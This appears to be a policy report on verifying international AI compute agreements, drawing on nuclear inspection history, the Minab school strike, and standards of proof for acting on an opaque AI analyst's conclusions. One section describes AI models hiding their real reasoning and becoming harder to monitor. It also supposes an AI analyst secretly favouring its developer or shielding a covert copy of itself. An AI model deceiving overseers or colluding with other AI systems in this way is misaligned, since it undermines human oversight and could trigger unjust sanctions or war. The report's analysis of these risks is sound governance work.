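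Visits also improve the analysis. They would show for certain what ten flagged buildings a year contained, and the AI analyst could use the results to correct its false-alarm rate.

### Establishing what a site does

A visit quickly shows whether a building contains AI chips, and roughly how many. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. In the simplest scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

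A short visit is much less useful for telling what the chips are computing, because a server looks the same whether it is training a model or answering users. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access.

Inspectors could use compute accounting, in which the operator declares every job its chips have done and the inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the inspectors subtract the declared jobs from the chips' total capacity to find how many chip-hours remain unexplained. In a 30-day month, 100,000 H100s provide 72 million chip-hours, and a training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 7 million. Inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the chip-hours to rule out such a run within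 the month, and more than 99% to rule out a run of 10²⁴. An operator could also spread a run over several months, so the total unexplained hours across those months would also have to stay low.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an outside connection just fast enough to carry answers to users. The group could run a finished model but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code, but they would need to enter the building to check the wiring.

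Operators will worry about trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could visit only the largest clusters and check whether the remote monitors on randomly chosen racks have been tampered with. If an operator had tampered with 1% of the racks, checking 300 racks at random would expose at least one case about 95% of the time.

Remote analysis can do more if the rule is simpler, such as a complete shutdown, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the last resort when monitoring leaves doubts about a declared site. A thermal satellite could check between visits that a large site's coolers were cold, but it couldn't check that a running site was serving only approved models. Somebody would still have to make sure the operator didn't move the chips elsewhere.

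### What an empty search is worth

A search that finds nothing gives other states some assurance. How much depends on their suspicion beforehand and on the miss rate, the chance that the search would overlook a real project:

Remaining chance = (prior chance × miss rate) ÷ (prior chance × miss rate + 1 − prior chance)

If a government starts with the same 20% suspicion as in the national image search, finding nothing again lowers that suspicion to 11% at a 50% detection rate, and to 2.4% at a 90% rate. A government that considers both rates equally likely should average the two miss rates, 50% and 10%, which leaves a suspicion of 7%.

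The detection rate is hard to know because nobody can count the sites a search has missed. Random inspections would hardly help. If one hidden site remained among 99,000 unflagged buildings, 1,000 random visits would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Governments could instead hide test sites on their own territory and see whether the AI analyst found them. Wasil and colleagues recommend red-teaming of this general kind, in which a friendly team tries to evade the rules. Such tests cover only the concealment methods the team thinks of, and an adversary may use others.

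Repeating a search may add little. A second empty search with a 50% detection rate would cut the remaining chance of a covert site from 11% to 6% if its failures were unrelated to those of the first. If both searches would miss a site in an old mine for the same reason, the chance would stay at 11%. An AI analyst could search a country every week and miss the same site each time.

Inspection rights also add assurance because a state that refuses a visit gives others a reason for suspicion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation. But access doesn't bring assurance quickly. Baker reports that in 2021 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states that had granted its broadest inspection rights had undeclared nuclear activities.

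### How many visits a test ban needed

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions, but scientists couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect some of the suspicious sites. In 1960 it proposed about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes this as a sample of 20% of unidentified events, while *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) puts it at about 30%. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven visits and the Soviet Union was offering three.

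The American position relied partly on a large overestimate of false alarms. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it had become apparent that the true number was about zero, according to Richards and Zavales.

Better data had already reduced the number of unidentified events during the negotiations. By August 1962, American officials expected only 10 to 15 unidentified Soviet events a year above the size limit they had proposed in 1960. Three visits would have covered 20 to 30% of these, the same share that the United States had wanted to cover with 20 visits. The comparison is imperfect because by then the proposed ban also covered smaller explosions, which were harder to identify.

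The dispute was about politics as well as seismology. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Burr and Montford add that Washington also saw inspections as a way to open up Soviet society, and that Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered his country's weakness. The treaty of August 1963 left out underground tests, and six countries, including the Soviet Union, conducted more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

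The solution came largely from comparing seismic waves that travel through the Earth's interior with those that travel along its surface. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong interior waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large. Researchers needed a new network of about 125 standardised stations to apply this method worldwide, so the progress depended on better collection as well as better analysis. By the late 1960s, remote monitoring had reached the standard Washington had wanted in 1963.

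Remote analysis could also wrongly rule out a real explosion. In December 1961 the United States exploded a nuclear device 350 metres below New Mexico, but seismic data put it about 130 kilometres down, far too deep for a human-made explosion. The inspection rules that Moscow had proposed would not have entitled anyone to visit the site. An AI system that wrongly classified a covert data centre as harmless with high confidence could likewise prevent an inspection.

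### Iraq before 1991

While IAEA inspectors routinely checked declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, Iraq worked on a secret weapons programme in neighbouring buildings. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Foreign intelligence also missed most of it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American-led coalition had two nuclear targets on its list on the eve of the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors later uncovered more than 20 sites. The coalition never attacked one of these, Furat, because it mistook the site for a general industrial plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

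The coalition had found the Tarmiya site, north of Baghdad, but analysts thought it might make centrifuges or missiles. Iraq was actually installing equipment there to enrich uranium with giant magnets, a method from the Manhattan Project that most experts considered too inefficient for anyone to choose. The main hall measured about 80 by 120 metres, and the site had a 175-megawatt substation. An AI analyst that compared electricity supply with each building's supposed purpose might have flagged the site, although the final power line ran underground.

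Inspectors worked out what Iraq was hiding by combining access to sites with intelligence. The first team on the ground ruled out centrifuges and missiles. An engineer then defected and described a huge magnetic enrichment project. In June 1991, observers detected Iraqis repeatedly burying and moving large round objects that might be parts of the magnets. Iraq kept inspectors out of one military site for three days, and it was empty when they got in.

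On 28 June the inspectors arrived unannounced at another site, near Fallujah. Guards again refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 lorries leaving through the back. The inspectors chased and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. Under pressure from the United Nations, Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes.

A covert AI project could also try to remove its equipment before inspectors arrived. At about 130 kilograms for each eight-chip server, 100,000 H100s would weigh 1,600 tonnes, or 80 loads for a 20-tonne lorry. The substation and chillers would be harder to remove. Nuclear inspectors can swab an empty building for uranium particles, but chips leave no comparable residue. An AI analyst could therefore make an inspection much more useful by watching satellite images between the demand for a visit and the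 inspectors' arrival, provided a satellite passed over in time.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Analysts who had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991 later overestimated them. Britain's Iraq Inquiry found that the discoveries of 1991 pushed later assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee towards the worst case. Iraq's accounts also left room for suspicion. The Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1998) explains that nobody could draw up a precise material balance because Iraq had never accurately reported its original stocks. An AI agreement would face a similar problem if the initial chip count were uncertain.

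Another Washington Institute commentary from the 1990s said it was prudent to assume that Iraq was still working on a bomb, and warned that a revived programme "would be almost impossible to detect". Someone with that view who was, for example, 90% sure that Iraq had banned weapons, and thought inspectors had only a 30% chance of finding them, would still be 86% sure after a search that found nothing.

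Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months. They found no stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. They also checked an intelligence claim that Iraq had been buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges. After visiting sites, interviewing staff and studying documents, the IAEA reported in March 2003 that it had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. Intelligence had correctly identified the purchases but not their purpose. The United States and Britain, which had used the intelligence to argue publicly for war, invaded that month. Investigators later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

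### Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor

At three later sites, remote images again showed a building or excavation more clearly than its purpose.

| Site | What outsiders learned without access | What inspectors added |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | An Iranian opposition group exposed the site in August 2002, and commercial images showed large underground halls. | In February 2003 they saw centrifuges that Iran was installing. They later found particles of highly enriched uranium. |
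| Fordow, Iran | Western agencies watched the construction for years but needed other intelligence to be confident of its purpose. | They confirmed in October 2009 that it was an enrichment plant. In January 2023 they found particles enriched to 83.7%, when Iran had declared a level of 60%. |
| Al Kibar, Syria | Satellites photographed the building, but its outer walls hid the reactor. Photographs from inside persuaded American officials in 2007. | Israel bombed it before any inspection. Inspectors found uranium particles in 2008, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it had "very likely" been a reactor. |

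Human sources were important in all three cases. More analysis of the same images might have strengthened suspicions about Al Kibar, but it couldn't have shown what was inside the building. The 2023 finding at Fordow is a closer parallel to a declared data centre. Inspectors already knew where the plant was and what it did, but they still needed samples from inside to learn that some of the uranium was enriched above the declared level.

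### The record of nuclear verification

Baker reviewed three groups of nuclear agreements: those against the spread of weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those banning tests. The strongest widely used verification system in each group had no known major failures and had detected the few serious violations states are known to have attempted. Weaker systems had done worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under IAEA agreements that focused on declared material.

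The IAEA responded to its failure in Iraq with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors take environmental samples almost anywhere in a state. To decide where to look, the IAEA still relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which Baker considers irreplaceable. A system that combines remote collection with access therefore has the better record.

That record is short, and a system that detected only half of all violations would still catch three out of three one time in eight. Baker acknowledges that the public wouldn't know about a programme that stayed secret, but thinks there are probably few such programmes, partly because states usually want rivals to know that they have nuclear weapons. This is less reassuring for AI, since a state might benefit more from a secretly trained model if nobody knew it existed.

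Remote monitoring has worked best for test bans. An international network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. It could do this because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but a training run produces no signal that travels nearly as far.

Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems that nuclear negotiators have already managed. This depends on developing secure ways to check chips without exposing the operator's secrets, and Baker assumes that inspectors can visit the chips.

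### National means and access together

The case for relying on national technical means is strongest for sites of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites can usually find without the host's permission if nobody hides them. The first US-Soviet agreements to limit nuclear arsenals, in 1972, are a precedent. Moscow rejected inspections as espionage, so both countries relied on satellites and other national technical means to verify them. If an AI treaty banned large undeclared clusters, the collector's main task would again be to find and count large objects.

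The argument for giving inspectors access is that the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work, so counting chips can't verify a limit on training the way counting missile launchers could verify a limit on launchers. Scher and Thiergart expect that even with power measurements, it would be difficult to classify what chips are doing when a state is trying to deceive the verifier. This argument is decisive for declared data centres, where better analysis of outside images can't replace logs, reruns or devices on the chips. For a ban on possession, national means could be largely enough to detect large, poorly concealed sites, and inspectors would be needed mainly for doubtful cases.

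*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines the two by dividing the task into checking declared computing and ruling out undeclared computing. It proposes six layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence, including human sources, hacking and interception

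Satellite images only supplement these layers. Each layer, if fully developed, is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a covert project, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time. Finding nothing would then reduce an estimated 20% chance that a project exists to about 3%.

The layers are less independent for a hidden site in a closed state. Monitoring devices can't be attached to a data centre that nobody has found, and chips made before the agreement may lack the necessary security features. The search would depend heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and a state that kept its staff isolated and loyal would weaken all three. Intercepted messages, chip accounting and satellite images would be valuable because they can fail for different reasons.

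The technical layers also need years of development, whereas governments could start human inspections much sooner. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. So in the near term, inspectors are more likely to replace technology than to be replaced by it.

Better AI could also make access harder to negotiate. Daley argues that improved analysis helps a verifier detect violations but also helps it infer secrets unrelated to the agreement. A strong AI analyst might work out how a rival designs its clusters from a few photographs of server racks and cables, so the host might agree to fewer visits. Fewer visits might still be enough if the same AI also produced a better list of suspected sites. If finding a covert project took an average of 1.9 visits, even the three a year that Khrushchev offered would be useful.

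## Whether an opaque AI's conclusion can justify enforcement

Suppose an AI analyst has judged 100 sites whose true purpose later became known, and it was right about 95 of them. It now identifies a building as a covert training site, based on millions of images, records and intercepts, but nobody can follow how it weighed them. The accused state says the building is a cold store and refuses all inspections, so the other parties to the treaty have only remote evidence. They must decide whether the AI's conclusion is enough to justify sanctions or harsher measures.

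### Being right and being able to show it

A government can be right about a covert site without being justified, for example if it picks a building at random and guesses correctly. It can also be justified in an accusation that turns out to be wrong, because good evidence can mislead. To justify the accusation to others, it also needs reasons that people who distrust it can check.

Philosophers disagree about whether reliability is enough for justification. Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. Laurence BonJour replied in 1980 with an imaginary clairvoyant called Norman, whose powers are reliable but who has no evidence that he has them. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but BonJour thinks it would be irrational of him to rely on that belief.

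The collector is better placed than Norman because it has the AI analyst's record, so it may well be justified in believing the accusation. But the accused state hasn't seen that record and would have little reason to trust one that its rival had compiled.

People accept unexplained methods when they can test the results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and they could see that their patients' fevers fell. Governments can't test an AI analyst in the same way because they don't have a comparable number of covert AI projects to test it on.

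### The argument for acting

The case for acting on the AI's conclusion has three premises:

1. What matters is how often the analyst is right, not whether anyone can follow its reasons.
2. Its record is good.
3. Waiting is dangerous.

There is a good argument for putting reliability first. Human experts can't fully explain their judgements either, and a government that insisted on explanations might end up with a less accurate analyst. But reasons also help people tell whether a new case resembles the old ones. Suppose most of the 100 past sites were Bitcoin mines and undeclared commercial data centres, and only four were state projects whose operators worked hard to hide them. Even if the AI got all four right, a system that was right only 47% of the time on such cases would also get all four right about one time in 20. Without reasons, analysts have only the AI's average accuracy over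 past cases that may be quite different from the new one. If they could see that the AI relied on cooling equipment, they could check whether the same clue was present at the supposed cold store.

The AI's record is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the chance that an accusation is right depends on how likely the building was to be covert beforehand. Suppose half of the 100 sites were covert and the errors were evenly divided, so the AI accused 95% of the covert sites and 5% of the innocent ones. It is then 19 times as likely to accuse a covert site as an innocent one. Its accusation would raise a 50% chance that the building is covert to 95%, a 20% chance to 83%, and a 1% chance to only 16%. The accuser and the accused will disagree most about the starting probability, which the AI's record can't establish.

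The AI's track record may also be a poor guide to its accuracy when an adversary is trying to deceive it. An operator can arrange evidence so that an analyst misses a site, and a third state that wanted two rivals to fight could produce a false accusation by planting invoices and radio traffic around a harmless warehouse. If investigators could see the AI's reasons, they might notice that all the suspicious evidence had appeared in the same month.

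Military use of AI shows the risk of assuming that a system has a good record. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied American strikes in Somalia during early use of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme. Civilian harm rose, and he found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. AI may not have caused the rise, since the United States also carried out more strikes in those years, but the rise does contradict the confident claim that AI had made targeting safer. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk is about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, an agency has no record of accuracy to cite when it relies on an AI's conclusion.

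The danger of waiting depends on the size of the forbidden run. With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁷ operations takes about ten months, so two weeks spent on another thermal image and a search of customs records would use only 5% of that time. A run of 10²⁵ takes three days, and no government could deliberate and act before it finished. Bombing the building afterwards would not undo the run, because a finished model fits on a few disks and the operator can copy it elsewhere. Delay is therefore most dangerous near the end of a long run, while a mistaken attack can start a war at any stage.

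### How the required probability rises

Those costs can be put into a short calculation. A measure is better than doing nothing if the harm it is expected to avoid exceeds the harm it is expected to cause, which gives:

Required probability = harm done if the accusation is false ÷ (harm done if false + harm avoided if true)

The table uses invented values, on a scale where an undisturbed covert project does 100 units of harm. The figures for harm avoided subtract any harm the measure itself causes.

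| Measure | Harm avoided if true | Harm done if false | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for answers | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Challenge inspection | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Sanctions | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| Military strike | 50 | 950 | 95% |

The probability threshold for a strike is too low because it assumes the alternative is to do nothing, which is seldom the case. If an inspection is possible, a strike has to be better than the inspection, which requires a probability of about 99% with these values. Sanctions are worse than an inspection at any probability, so they make sense only after a state has refused an inspection.

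In the hard case, the state has refused a visit. If the chance that it was guilty started at 20%, the AI's accusation raised it to 83%. Suppose also that 90% of guilty states would refuse a visit, as would 45% of innocent ones, because they have other secrets in the building. The refusal then doubles the odds of guilt and brings the chance to about 90%. On these numbers, sanctions would be justified but a strike would not.

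Different values can reverse that result. Someone who believes that attacking a nuclear-armed state would lead to nuclear war, even if the accusation were true, would assign a negative value to the harm avoided, and no probability would be high enough to justify the attack. Someone who believes that a covert project could end in human extinction might instead put the harm avoided at 50,000 units, which would lower the required probability to about 2%. Both could accept the same AI report and still disagree about what is at stake, and better analysis of images and invoices would not resolve that disagreement.

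Governments would find it very hard to agree on those values in the middle of a crisis. Daley imagines an agreement whose parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. They could also set a standard of evidence for each consequence then, before anyone knew which state would be accused.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The case shows what can happen when people act on a site identification that software has processed, although nobody was enforcing a treaty.

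The school had been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base until it was fenced off and converted, according to an Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). American records still listed it as a Guard facility, although evidence to the contrary was easy to find. The school had maintained a website for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. An American intelligence analyst had noted the building's changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Identifying the building correctly therefore depended on analysis of the available evidence, and that analysis failed.

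Sources disagree about how much AI was to blame for the strike on a school in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the people who had built the target list. Albergotti argued that an AI system would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, since a deeper look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Six months later, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among a series of preventable failures.

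The software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Bloomberg's sources said it recommended the site for attack and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much. Some had expected it to flag outdated intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in the intelligence.

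These accounts are compatible. People left a false label in a database, and the software passed it on to other people who thought the software had checked it. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may be right, but a human who approves a recommendation without checking it provides little protection. According to EconoTimes, Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes, and the military's specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site.

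A short, readable reason might have prevented the strike. If the recommendation had included the age of the label and the date of the last image behind it, a reviewer would have had an obvious reason to ask whether the label was out of date. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This is a sensible use of AI if staff can see what it checked. Otherwise, they may trust the checking system as uncritically as they trusted Maven.

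The aftermath is also relevant to whether other states would believe an accuser. Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. On 9 March President Trump nevertheless suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, the type of missile used. The Business Standard reports that no official has offered evidence for this. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

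### Standards that courts and agencies use

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has had to decide what it takes to prove secret conduct, although no court could rule on a covert AI project in time to stop it.

In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain claimed that Albania had arranged for Yugoslavia to lay the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice rejected that claim because such a serious charge needed more certainty than Britain's evidence provided. It still held Albania responsible, on the narrower ground that Albania must have known about the mines and failed to warn ships. Naval experts had visited the coast and concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anyone laying them.

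The judgment partly favours those who collect intelligence to enforce a treaty. The court accepted that a state controls its own territory, so its accusers can seldom get direct proof and may rely more freely on inference. But it gave special weight to "a series of facts linked together and leading logically to a single conclusion". An AI analyst could help to assemble such a series, but its conclusion alone would not qualify, because judges couldn't examine the links. The court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel to collect mines as evidence, although it did not disregard the mines. Stolen power records could raise the same difficulty.

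In 1986 the International Court of Justice decided Nicaragua's case against the United States over American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The United States had defended its actions partly by accusing Nicaragua of arming rebels in El Salvador. The court accepted that weapons had crossed Nicaraguan territory until early 1981, but found too little evidence that the Nicaraguan government was responsible for any later traffic. It also gave more weight to officials' statements against their own country's interest than to statements that served it. By that standard, a court would give little weight to a conclusion from the accuser's own AI analyst and a lot to an admission by the accused state's AI.

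The Oil Platforms case is the closest to a dispute over a strike. American forces attacked Iranian platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American frigate. The United States pleaded self-defence, so in 2003 the court required it to prove that Iran was behind those incidents. The court found the American images of alleged Iranian missile sites insufficiently clear. The United States also showed that other mines in the area carried Iranian serial numbers, and the court called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that the majority hadn't stated its standard of proof. She saw general agreement only that graver charges require more confidence in the evidence. No judgment gives the required confidence as a number.

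Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for analysis by American intelligence agencies, ties phrases to probabilities. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95%, and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. The directive separates an analyst's confidence in the evidence from the probability of the event. An agency might think it likely that a building houses a covert project but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one informant.

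ICD 203 also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, distinguish evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and argue clearly. An opaque AI's conclusion could meet the probability standard but fail all the others. The directive governs reports, so it doesn't set how probable a violation must be before a president may act.

### Photographs of Cuba, slides about Iraq

Governments usually have to persuade other governments rather than judges. On 25 October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell showed the council satellite images, played intercepted calls and presented drawings of mobile laboratories as evidence that Iraq had banned weapons. Stevenson's evidence held up and Powell's did not, but even photographs need interpretation.

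Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later wrote that one of the first Cuban pictures looked to him like a field cleared for a farm. He had to take the experts' word that it showed a missile site. The experts knew what to look for partly because Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, had supplied missile manuals. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, could also point to Stevenson's record. In April 1961, two days before the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs, Stevenson had shown the United Nations a picture of a supposedly defecting Cuban aircraft, unaware that the CIA had painted it to look like one.

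The 1962 evidence was strong because others could test it. Allied experts could study the same photographs, and low-level flights soon produced much sharper ones. Stevenson challenged the Soviet Union to get Cuba's permission for a UN team to visit the sites. Three days later, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Even with strong evidence, President Kennedy had acted in proportion to the risk of error and escalation by starting with a naval blockade instead of an air strike.

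Powell's audience could test much less. One of his images showed bunkers at Taji with a vehicle that he identified as a decontamination truck, a sign of chemical weapons. Nine days later, Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the council that the activity could just as easily have been routine. Powell's drawings of mobile laboratories relied mainly on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, whom council members couldn't question. He had talked to German intelligence and later admitted that he had made the story up. Investigators later found no stockpiles, which has made similar presentations harder to believe.

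An official inquiry into American intelligence on Iraq found another error that an AI analyst could easily repeat. Analysts had seen growing activity at suspected chemical sites, but the United States had also been photographing those sites more often, which may explain the apparent increase. An opaque system could make this mistake without anyone noticing, but an outsider could spot it from a dated list of the images the system used.

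### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Current AI systems readily explain their conclusions at length when asked, but an explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time.

That model is old, but newer ones still have the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.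 Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) argues that developers shouldn't sacrifice scrutiny for greater capability, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

For enforcement, the AI's real reasons matter less than whether its stated reasons are true and sufficient. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. Similarly, anyone with an image of a building can count the chillers on its roof without knowing why the AI singled it out. But an AI could still support a false accusation by citing 10 true facts and leaving out 30 that point the other way. Reviewers therefore need access to the evidence it rejected as well as the evidence it cites.

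An AI system's training may also bias its conclusions. An American system might have learned from years of reports by agencies that already suspected China, and so repeat their suspicions as findings. The developer may also have an interest in the result, since an AI company that wanted its government to lift a limit on training would benefit if its own system found that a rival was cheating. Bias could arise without anyone falsifying anything. If developers rewarded the system whenever human analysts agreed with it, they would be training it to produce the conclusions those analysts expected.

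The AI might also favour an outcome of its own. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended". An AI analyst that favoured its developer could exaggerate the evidence against a competitor. One that favoured more freedom for AI systems could overlook a covert project, particularly one running a copy of the same model. There is no public evidence that any intelligence system has done either, but a small bias would be hard to see and would compound across pieces of evidence. In the earlier example of a warm building with unexplained power use and suspicious shipments, exaggerating each of the three independent likelihood ratios by half would raise the chance that the building housed a covert project from 52% to 78%.

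Human analysts also have biases, and their governments have interests. But analysts differ from one another, and occasionally one objects. An agency can run thousands of copies of one AI system, and all of them will have the same bias.

### Making the conclusion checkable

The simplest remedy is to treat the AI's output as a lead. The system identifies the cold store, and people then look for evidence that would be convincing without the AI, such as a 100-megawatt substation, a customs record or a technician's testimony. Many opaque conclusions would then be supported by ordinary evidence. This approach fails when the conclusion depends on thousands of tiny clues, none of which means much alone, or when the decisive evidence is inside the building.

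Testing an opaque AI's predictions can partly make up for not understanding its reasoning. Before the next satellite pass, the AI could predict what the images will show if the building houses a covert training project, for instance that the coolers will stay warm through a holiday weekend when a nearby factory shuts down. If that would happen at 80% of covert sites and 10% of innocent ones, a correct prediction multiplies the odds that the site is covert by 8, even if nobody understands how the AI reached its original conclusion. The accuser could lodge an encrypted copy of each prediction with a neutral state and release the key later to prove that the prediction came before the images. Reviewers would still need to estimate the two percentages themselves and see all the predictions, including the failures.

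Two AI models could also test the conclusion, one arguing for the accusation and the other for the accused state, while human judges check the facts each relies on. Agreement between two models from the same country adds little, since leading models often make similar errors. It would be far more persuasive if an American and a Chinese model agreed about a site in China, for the reason the court gave in Nicaragua's case. China probably wouldn't offer a model that might confirm the charge, so a neutral country's model may be the best that accusers can get.

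States could instead build one AI analyst together. Engineers from both sides would inspect its training data and test it on sites that each side had secretly prepared. Daley describes a jointly governed technical secretariat that would receive authentic records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and request access when something looked wrong. An AI analyst inside such a body would not belong to the accuser. But each state would know which system it had to fool and could practise against a copy. Each might also suspect the other of planting a hidden fault during training. A joint system seems best suited to checking declared records, with each side keeping its own secret analyst to look for hidden sites.

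Sharing the raw data is the best way to help others check a conclusion, but it gives away secrets. In 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch site, and amateur astronomers soon worked out which American spy satellite had taken it. The picture also revealed how sharp the satellite's images were. The spy-plane photographs of Cuba that the United States released in 1962 gave away less, because the Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 two years earlier and already knew what its cameras could do.

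Commercial satellites make evidence easier to share, since a government can name a place and a date and anyone can buy the image. Buyers should get it from companies in several countries, because AI can now produce a convincing fake. The accusing government can then use its secret sources only to decide where to look, and build the public case from evidence that others can obtain. Intercepted calls and informants' reports have no such public substitute, and revealing them could end the flow of information or get someone killed.

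All these remedies take time and most need someone's cooperation, so they are better suited to sanctions and demands for inspection than to emergencies. That is a reason to build them into an agreement before anyone makes an accusation.

### Proposals to sabotage or bomb rival projects

Some strategists would act against rival AI projects without waiting for a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a situation they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI, its rivals would sabotage it, by means ranging from covert interference with training runs to attacks on data centres. They argued that the leading powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

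CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), by former White House official Jacob Stokes, recommends that American policymakers use a simulated scenario to work out when and how they would try to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide range of tasks. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the statement that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and a suggestion that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes has also said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. CNAS is recommending preparation, not an attack, and the most useful part of that preparation is settling the standard of evidence in advance.

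Deterrence depends on that standard more than it may seem. A state deciding whether to cheat compares its chance of punishment if it cheats with its chance of punishment if it complies:

Deterrent effect = (chance of punishment if cheating − chance of punishment if complying) × penalty

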